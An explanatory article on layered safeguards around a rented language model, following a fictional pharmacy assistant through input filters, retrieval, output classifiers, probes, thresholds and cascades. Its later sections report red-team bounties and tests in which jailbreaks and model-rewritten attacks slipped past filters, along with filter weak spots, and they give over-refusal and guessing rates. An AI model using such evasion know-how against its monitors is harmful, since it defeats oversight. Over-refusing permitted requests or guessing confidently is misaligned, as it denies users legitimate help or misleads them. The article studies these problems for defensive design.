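# Safety filters, retrieval and fact checks around a deployed language model

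## The path of a request and the errors each layer is meant to catch

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes an answer to a request one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A company that builds a product on a model can rent the model from a provider instead of running it. The company's software then sends each request to the provider through an application programming interface (API) and receives the answer the same way.

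The company or the provider can put other programs along that route. One may reject requests for dangerous help. Another may fetch a document for the model to work from, or compare the finished answer with that document. Each of these programs is a layer, meaning a component outside the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) that acts on a request, its context or an answer while the system is serving the request. Layers supplement safety training, in which a developer adjusts the weights so that the model tends to refuse harmful requests.

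### One question at a pharmacy

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on an online pharmacy's website for the maximum daily dose of Veltadol, an imaginary painkiller. The website's software sends the question in an API call, along with the pharmacy's standing instructions.

The request first goes to the input filter. A safety filter checks whether a text breaks a content policy, and an input filter is a safety filter that checks requests. Input filters range from a simple list of banned words to a guard model, which is a second language model trained or prompted for this job. The customer's question is ordinary, but people who ask about safe doses use many of the same words as people who ask about fatal ones. The policy allows the customer's question, so blocking it would be an over-refusal.

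The software then searches the pharmacy's patient leaflets, finds the passage on adult doses, and adds it to the prompt beside the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model can now answer from the leaflet instead of from what it learned in training, and it writes that adults should take no more than six tablets in 24 hours.

An output filter checks that answer before the customer sees it. Some output filters examine the answer alone. An exchange classifier assesses it together with the request, which helps because an answer consisting of a single number may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Finally, the fact check compares the claims in the answer with the leaflet or the results of a new search. Here the leaflet and the answer both give six tablets, so the reply is sent.

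*Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) introduces a pipeline, Wildflare GuardRail, with nearly the same order: an input check that rejects unsafe requests, retrieval from a database, generation, a check for hallucinations, and a repair step that rewrites answers that fail the check. Most of this order is common sense, since fetching documents for a request that the filter will reject wastes effort, and nobody can compare an answer with its sources before both exist. The pipeline differs from the pharmacy's in one place. After generation, it checks for hallucinations but not for harmful content, on the grounds that well-developed models seldom produce any. This relies on the provider's safety training, and a pharmacy has more to lose than most businesses if that training fails.

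### Three errors that come apart

The pharmacy's answer can fail in three ways. It can contain harmful content, meaning content that the policy forbids. It can also make a claim that the supplied documents do not support, or make a false claim. A claim is *grounded* if the supplied documents support it, even if those documents are wrong, and *factual* if it is true, whatever the documents contain.

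An ungrounded claim is often also false. In one sample exchange that Han and colleagues use for their hallucination detector, the question is when the group behind the song "Highwire" formed. The supplied text names the Rolling Stones and gives 1962, but the answer gives 1988. The answer contradicts both the source and the facts, so checking it against either would expose the error. The harder cases are those that pass one test and fail another, and the pharmacy example can illustrate all of them.

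Suppose the maker of Veltadol lowered the daily limit last month from eight tablets to six, and the pharmacy hasn't replaced the old leaflet. Retrieval finds that leaflet, and the model tells the customer that eight tablets a day are safe. The answer is grounded but false, so a fact check against the leaflet will pass it. Retrieval may even have caused the error, if the model had learned the new limit in training and would have given it without the leaflet.

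Now suppose the search mistakenly returns the leaflet for a children's syrup, which doesn't mention tablets. The model answers from its training that the limit is six. The answer is true but ungrounded, so a strict fact check will flag it. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the pharmacy wants. If it has promised that every dose it quotes will trace back to a leaflet, the check has worked as intended, even though it withholds a correct answer from the customer.

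In the third case, a customer writes that he means to poison a relative and asks how much Veltadol it would take. The model gives the right figure from the overdose section of the current leaflet. No pharmacy should send this answer, but it is accurate and grounded, so checking it against better sources would only confirm it.

People use the word "hallucination" for both the second and third kinds of error, though a low rate of one does not guarantee a low rate of the other. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, uses the word on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard for a wrong answer to a factual question, with no documents involved. In the firm's test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, graders look for hallucinations by comparing each piece of work with the task's source documents.

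The table shows which of these errors each layer is meant to catch. It lists fact checks against the leaflet and against a fresh search separately because they miss different errors.

| Layer | What it reads | Error it targets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request | Harmful content, before the model writes any | Everything that first appears in the answer: false doses, unsupported claims, harmful replies to innocent-looking requests |
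| Retrieval | The request and the document collection | False claims that come from missing or outdated knowledge | Errors in the documents; a model that ignores them; harmful intent |
| Output filter | The answer, alone or with the request | Harmful content in the answer | A wrong dose in polite, ordinary language |
| Fact check against the supplied documents | The answer and the retrieved passages | Unsupported claims | False claims that the passages support; accurate but harmful answers |
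| Fact check against a fresh search | The answer and newly found pages | False claims | Errors that the new pages share; accurate but harmful answers |

The outdated leaflet in this table is hard to catch. Of the two fact checks, only the one that runs a fresh search can catch it, and only if the search finds a better source than the pharmacy's own files. It is often easier to fix the problem outside the pipeline, by having whoever is responsible for the leaflets replace the old one.

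### Why training the model is not enough

Safety training adds no step to the path of a request, but changing it means changing the weights, which a pharmacy that rents a model by the request usually can't access. When the maker of Veltadol lowers the limit, the pharmacy can replace one leaflet in its collection, and the next customer's prompt will include the new figure. Rules can also be updated without retraining. Han and colleagues give the example of a small program that extracts links from an answer and checks them against a service that lists malicious sites. When a new phishing address is discovered, it only has to be added to the list.

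Rules catch fixed patterns, such as a link or a banned term, but miss dangerous meanings expressed in ordinary words. Retrieval ranks documents by likely relevance, so it cannot guarantee that a particular term never appears in an answer. Filters that are trained classifiers may need further training when the policy changes, which weakens the claim that layers can adapt without retraining. Even then, the company would retrain a small filter and leave the language model unchanged.

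The other reason is that one provider's customers need different policies. A pharmacy must discuss doses. A homework helper for schoolchildren should perhaps refer such questions to an adult, and a service for hospital toxicologists needs the overdose figures that the pharmacy should withhold. Safety training gives all three the same model. Each can adjust it a little with standing instructions in the prompt, but this works only if the model follows them. A separate filter can apply a different policy for each customer. Han and colleagues point to Llama Guard, a guard model that works with different lists of forbidden categories for different applications, and note that its reliability depends on how well the underlying model interprets those categories.

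Their own filter, by contrast, sorts requests only into safe and unsafe, on the reasoning that a service should reject any unsafe request, whatever kind of risk it poses. This makes the training data cleaner, since public datasets often differ on whether they label an insult to a minority "toxicity" or "bias". It also means customers can configure very little. The toxicologists, for example, could not switch off the rule about overdoses and keep the rule about threats.

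### How often the newest models still guess

Models make far fewer false claims than they did a year ago, but the best measurements from late 2026 show that they still guess a good deal, so these layers still matter.

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions across 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The model gets no documents or search tool and is instructed to answer only if confident, since declining is better than being wrong. A second model sorts the answers into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a response of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

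From these classes comes the "hallucination rate". With *i* for the number of incorrect answers, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for questions not attempted:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it could not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It therefore gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is under 5% of all the questions.

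Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version, 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and a private test set. The results for four leading models are below. Figures preceded by "about" are calculated from the firm's published net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, and its other published numbers.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
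|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 79%, and when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses more than half the time. OpenAI's newest models do too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate of guessing when the model doesn't know the answer at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Since Astra's accuracy is below Fable's, it must get at least 12% of all questions wrong.

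A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, among the three lowest at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero. But for a pharmacy that supplies its own leaflets, a model that readily declines may be more useful than one that remembers many facts. Jackson and colleagues suggest the same for products that can pass a question to a search tool, but they tested models without tools, so their results can't show whether this is true.

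Progress has been fast but uneven. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8 out of 100, and Fable now scores 67. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from the earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. In version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate is 50% and its successor's is worse, at 59%.

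These numbers can't be used to predict how often the pharmacy's assistant will be wrong. The test questions were chosen to be hard, and the dose of a common painkiller is much easier than the heating value of coke. With a leaflet in the prompt, the model also has much less to recall. But the tested models were explicitly told to decline when unsure, and several of the strongest still guessed half the time or more when they lacked the answer. Asking the model in the prompt to be honest about uncertainty is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. A wrong dose can look exactly like a right one, so something outside the model has to supply the fact or check it.

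### Three measures of a layer

Whether a given layer is worth adding depends on what it catches, what it wrongly stops and how long it makes people wait.

*Recall* is the share of bad cases that a check catches. If 200 requests ask the pharmacy's assistant for help in harming someone, and the input filter stops 180 of them, its recall is 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable cases that the check flags. If the same filter stops 50 out of 10,000 acceptable requests, its false positive rate is 0.5%. Both measures are needed, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. They also apply to a fact check, where the bad cases are unsupported or false claims.

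*Time to first token* is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. If the input filter takes 0.1 seconds, retrieval 0.3 and the model another 0.6 to produce its first token, the customer waits one second. This assumes streaming, in which the website shows each piece of the answer as the model produces it. If an output filter has to check the whole answer first, the customer must also wait for the model to finish. A 200-token reply takes two seconds to write at 100 tokens a second, which brings the wait to three seconds plus the time the filter takes.

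How much the added delay matters depends on the model behind the filter. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a wait of 231.55 seconds, almost four minutes, before the first token of the answer, and then a speed of 103 tokens per second. Users would not notice an extra tenth of a second in a wait that long. The pharmacy's customers expect a reply about as fast as a web page, so it would more likely choose a quicker model or a lower effort setting, and customers would then notice the delay from each layer.

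## Choosing a safety filter and setting its threshold

### Writing the policy first

The pharmacy has to write its content policy before it can choose a filter. The policy has to list both the forbidden subjects and the questions the assistant should answer, such as what the maximum dose is or what to do after taking too much. If it only forbids "information about overdoses", the filter will block a question from a parent whose child has just swallowed four tablets.

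Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes its policies in two halves like this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the document a constitution. In its example about chemical weapons, the harmless half includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, and the harmful half includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues consider the harmless half essential for limiting over-refusals.

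Because the rules are plain text, a language model can turn them into training data. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team then translates and rephrases the examples to produce more of them, and adds attacks that a third model has invented. When the policy changes, the team edits the rules, generates new data and retrains the filter, without having to label thousands of new examples by hand.

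A policy can also grade content by severity. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* defines four levels for self-harm. First aid and medical discussion count as safe, a character's suicide in a novel as low, advice on how to injure oneself as medium, and instructions for a fatal method as high. A nurse who asks about the toxic dose of Veltadol and a customer who wants to die may write almost the same sentence, yet these definitions put them at opposite ends of the scale. The pharmacy should collect such pairs while it writes the policy and decide what should happen to each, because they will be the most useful cases for comparing filters later.

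### Five kinds of filter

**Word and pattern rules** check a text against a list and report whether it matches. They suit anything with a fixed form, such as a card number, but not meanings expressed in ordinary words. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) includes both partners' blocklists and trained classifiers among its tools for detecting child sexual abuse material.

**Small text classifiers** are models trained to give a request or an answer a score or level for each of a fixed set of categories. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a filter that combines several classifiers to assign one of four severity levels for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Optional yes-or-no classifiers detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. A classifier like this is a good choice when traffic is heavy and the policy resembles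 the categories it was trained on. It may be weaker in languages that were less common in its training data. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers for its four main categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so a pharmacy with Polish customers has to run its own tests in Polish.

**Guard models** are language models, so they can process the policy, the request and the answer together and follow a policy with exceptions. They output a label or a probability. Each check requires a second model call. A company can prompt a general model to act as the guard or fine-tune a model by training it further on examples. Sharma and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it let them fix weaknesses that testers found, and because a small specialised model costs less to run than a large general one.

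Benchmark tables usually rank guard models by F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 can hide over-refusal. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. A guard that catches 900 of the harmful prompts and flags 40 harmless ones scores 92.8. A guard that catches 920 and flags 80 scores 92.0, less than a point lower, but it wrongly flags twice as many harmless prompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their chip start-up's guard model came within one F1 point of the strongest open guard model while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Buyers should ask for the false positive rate separately.

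**Guard models that reason before deciding** write out an analysis and then a verdict. They suit new policies that have no training data yet, or borderline cases that a human will review, since the reviewer can read the analysis. The reasoning always adds delay, and the evidence that it improves accuracy is limited. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three prompted versions of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including one that reasoned step by step. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Google's models as guards against hacking requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before its verdict, had a slightly higher weighted error than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.21% against 2.04%). Pro flagged fewer harmless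 security questions but missed more attacks. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

**Probes** don't process the text at all. A probe is a very small classifier that works on the served model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

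*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed *x*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run even a small guard model alongside it.

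A probe can also use extra computation only when its score is uncertain. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds terms for combinations of activations, one degree at a time, stopping once the score is close to 0 or 1. On some categories of harmful prompt, this method raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe, and stopping early performed about as well as computing every term.

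The pharmacy can't use its own probe because it rents its model and never receives the activations. Only the provider, or a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, can build one. The probe will probably need retraining whenever the model changes, since new weights produce new activations.

### What the API providers supply

Some filters may already be running on the pharmacy's requests, depending on the provider. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, filters are on by default. Microsoft blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above, in both prompts and answers. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and answers for protected text and code. Customers can adjust these settings, but according to Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, only customers Microsoft has approved can switch a category off.

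Google's *Safety settings* describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Unlike Azure's, these filters are all off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Other protections always run, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what they cover. A pharmacy that moves from Azure to Gemini without changing any settings therefore loses its self-harm filter, and Google's adjustable filters include no category of that name.

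OpenAI's API has two separate systems. The first is a free moderation model, which runs only if the customer requests it. According to OpenAI, it scores both the request and the answer between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. It blocks nothing, so the customer's software has to act on the scores. When the API streams the answer, the scores arrive only after the last token, when the user may have already read the whole answer.

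The second system enforces OpenAI's own policies, and customers don't control it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, at present mainly for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. If a customer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If that continues, usually for seven days, the customer's whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can instead block a single end user if the customer attaches an anonymous identifier to each request. The pharmacy should attach these identifiers, because otherwise one persistent visitor could shut down the assistant for everyone. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes further monitoring for models that the company rates as high or critical risks for hacking.

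Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, from Claude 4 on, classifiers check an answer as it streams and can stop it partway through. The API marks a stopped answer with the stop reason "refusal". Software that ignores this marker could present a partial answer as complete.

Customers configure Amazon's filters, Bedrock Guardrails, themselves. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six categories. Customers can set the strength separately for prompts and answers and choose between blocking and only reporting, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The console's default strength is medium for five categories and high for prompt attacks, according to Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, which is documentation for a third-party management tool. The filters also work on models hosted elsewhere,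 according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), so a company that uses several providers can apply one policy to all of them.

The same setting name can have opposite effects on different platforms. In AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a higher strength blocks more content. At Google and Microsoft, a "high" threshold blocks less, because it blocks only the most probable or most severe content. Microsoft's overview labels "high" as the most restrictive setting, although it also describes that setting as flagging the least content. An engineer who copied "high" from AWS to Microsoft Azure for stricter filtering would loosen the filter.

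### Setting the threshold

Most filters output a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks. That choice depends on what the score measures. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated to reflect likelihood, so about 80% of texts that score 0.8 should belong in the category. Likelihood is different from severity. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me", which may be more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though the second describes something worse. The Gemini API blocks on probability alone, while the default method in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, for enterprise customers, also uses severity. For the pharmacy, an ambiguous question about a fatal dose may score low on probability but still deserve attention.

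A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more acceptable ones. Since harmful requests are rare, the second effect is usually much larger than people expect. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. With a recall of 95%, the filter catches 950 of them and misses 50. The number of wrong blocks depends on how the filter treats the other 999,000:

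| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Acceptable requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds low, ten out of every eleven blocked people did nothing wrong. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

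share of blocks that are correct = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When harmful requests are rarer, a smaller share of the filter's blocks are correct. If only 0.01% of requests were harmful, the filter in the bottom row would catch 95 of them and block about 500 acceptable requests, so 16% of its blocks would be correct. A company needs a better filter to move down the table, because raising the threshold alone would also lower the recall.

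One way to choose the threshold is to decide how many false positives, or harmless messages wrongly blocked, are acceptable, and then catch as much harmful content as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output filters and chose the one that stopped the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under set limits on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

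Kramár and colleagues instead assigned a weight to each kind of error and minimised the weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that wrongly flagging some security questions is acceptable.

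The pharmacy should not copy the last of these weights. Harmless questions that resemble attacks are a small part of Google's traffic, but a pharmacy's main traffic is questions about how much of a drug is too much. This kind of over-refusal is hard to see in an overall average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a guard, did better on ordinary prompts (0.3%) and worse on the other two (14% and 20%). Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A company therefore needs to measure false positives separately on the harmless requests that most resemble its forbidden ones.

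The threshold also needs rechecking over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies based on particular scores may need recalibrating. A threshold of 0.7 may block a different set of people after an upgrade.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of what a strict filter catches and what its drawbacks are. Its filters target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not cover most of the pharmacy's policy, but the trade-offs are the same.

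The 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues places one guard model before Claude and another after it. At each token, the output filter predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the score crosses the threshold. The team tested two versions of this system, and readers can easily mistake their separate results for the performance of a single version.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break the first version of the filters. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the filters also refused about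 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for use in a product.

For the second version, the team used smaller guard models, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. They then tested it on synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including kinds left out of the training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure is only a rough estimate because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

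The filter tested against thousands of hours of human attacks was too strict to deploy, and the one with the low refusal rate faced only automated attacks. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that a single filter could resist skilled people and also rarely refuse ordinary users. In a later summary, Anthropic also mentions that one participant in a bounty programme found a universal jailbreak.

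Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed, using a sample of the prompts from the human test. With only Claude's safety training, 14% of these prompts succeeded. The input filter reduced this to 2%, and the output filter to 0.5%. A company that tests only its classifier would miss some programming errors. One report from the human test looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output filter had flagged the answer.

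### The 2026 version

Separate filters for the request and the answer can each pass their half of an exchange that is harmful as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks the request and answer together as the answer is written. It was harder to break than the two separate filters but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to check the answers.

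The team reduced the computation required by using a cascade, in which a lightweight first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because a flag there leads to a second look instead of a refusal. The team first built a cascade from two guard models, one about a third the size of the other. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check.

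The red-teaming, in which people are paid to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, followed the same plan for all four designs. Attackers received API access and eight forbidden questions, and had to find one strategy that worked across them. A language model graded each answer against a list of the key points in an unguarded model's answers, and an answer with at least half the unguarded model's score counted as a success. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The largest payouts ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Because some designs received more attacks than others, the team compared the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts:

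| System | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
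| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear. The differences in robustness are less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were only as robust as the cascade of two guard models, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives firmer evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old filters' rate. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the team changed the rewards and half the questions during testing, and the filters protected different Claude models.

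Determined attackers still find gaps in every kind of filter, but in about 1,700 hours of work none found a strategy that got the final system to answer all eight questions. No bounty participant found one for the earlier cascade either, though experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured this in a month-long shadow deployment, where the filter ran on live traffic without affecting the answers. The 0.05% includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. In the worked example above, 0.1% of requests were harmful, so a filter that caught 95% of them would refuse at least 0.095% of traffic. Either requests for help with these weapons are much rarer than in that example or the filter misses many of them, and we can't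 tell which from traffic figures alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with two baselines. In the text they use the 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues, and Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop. Their own table gives 0.073% for the old design, measured in the week after they deployed their own build of it. The drop from that baseline is about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The second comparison is more useful for choosing between designs, since the same team built all four and measured them on production traffic.

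The cost figures also have two baselines. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old filters' cost, while the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's summary is the added computing as a share of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0. The two roughly agree, since the old filters' overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

#### Why a probe and a guard model work well together

Once the probe escalates an exchange, the final score combines both checks, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the guard model at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations like this on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. The probe alone did almost as well as a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did much better than either alone, and better than a pair of guard models.

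The likely reason is that the probe and the guard model make different mistakes. When the team ranked the exchanges by each check's harm scores, the probe's ranking agreed less with the guard model's than two guard models' rankings agreed with each other. A second guard model adds little because it tends to miss what the first one missed. The probe uses the served model's activations instead of the text, so it can catch some of what remains. For a company without access to activations, a second filter of a different kind may likewise help more than a slightly better one of the same kind. However, the evidence covers only one kind of pair and one field of harm.

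The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If an answer turns harmful in its third paragraph, ordinary training would teach the probe to give the harmless first paragraph a high score too. The team therefore gave most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could still score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. Each change lowered the attackers' success rate, and using both lowered it the most. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did.

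### What a cascade costs

Every request pays for the first stage, and only the escalated share pays for the second. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per request of the two stages and *e* is the share escalated, the average cost is:

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the cascade of two guard models, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. Setting the second stage's compute, *c*₂, to 1 gives 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, so the cascade uses less than half the compute of running the larger model on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

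This explains the switch to a probe. When the first stage uses three quarters of the compute, improving the second can't reduce the total much. With a probe, *c*₁ is close to zero, and escalating 5.5% of traffic to a guard model of the same size as before adds 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

The formula doesn't account for the harmful requests a cascade misses. In a simple cascade, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. If the first stage passes 10% of harmful requests, the cascade catches at most 90%, even with a perfect second stage. The first threshold should therefore be low, and the company should base it on how many harmful requests escape in testing, not on how much it wants to save. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the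 first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal tests.

### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

Google's probes guard Gemini against requests for help with hacking. Unlike Anthropic's, they check only the request, so they can't catch harm that first appears in the answer. Anthropic's probe can only pass an exchange or escalate it, whereas the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. It passes requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only those in between to a guard model. This avoids a second check on obvious attacks, but it also blocks an innocent user without a second check when the probe wrongly gives their request a high score.

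The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a guard. The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade could also match or beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. That cheaper cascade presumably escalates only about 2% of requests, because by the formula, a nearly free probe that escalates 8% of typical requests would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash. The error bars are wide, and the ranking of the best designs could easily change in another test.

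In Google's tests, a simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of very long ones, because averaging diluted the few tokens that mattered. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens missed only 3% of the long ones, although Google had trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. A company whose product accepts long documents should test its filter at that length, regardless of its results on short questions.

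Every filter that Kramár and colleagues compared missed some publicly known jailbreaks. When a language model rewrote each attack to disguise it, the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 21%. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues do not expect those probes to stop attackers who adapt.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether content concerns a dangerous field, such as biology. If it does, a monitor that uses more compute judges whether the content is harmful. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' own system looks for jailbreaks directly. Recognising biology is easier than recognising bad intent, so a topic filter should miss fewer dangerous requests, but these are rare, and the filter also escalates harmless biology questions, such as students' homework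 on cells.

The savings depend on how common the topic is. A general chatbot gets few biology questions, so *e* is small and the second stage rarely runs. At the pharmacy, nearly every request concerns drugs, so a topic filter for drugs would escalate almost everything. The pharmacy would then run both stages on most requests, which would take more computation than running the second stage alone. Its first stage would have to separate ordinary questions about doses from suspicious ones, and training it to do so would require the pairs of similar questions the pharmacy collected while writing its policy.

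## Retrieving sources and making the model answer from them

Much of the quality of retrieval depends on how the pharmacy chooses and prepares its documents before any customer asks a question.

### Choosing, dating and splitting the documents

The pharmacy first has to decide which documents the assistant may use. The manufacturers' current leaflets contain few errors but don't cover every question. Adding medical websites would cover more questions and bring in more mistakes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools for lawyers. Ask Practical Law AI, which has the narrowest collection, searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers and gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which search statutes and court decisions, gave incomplete answers to 18% and 25%.

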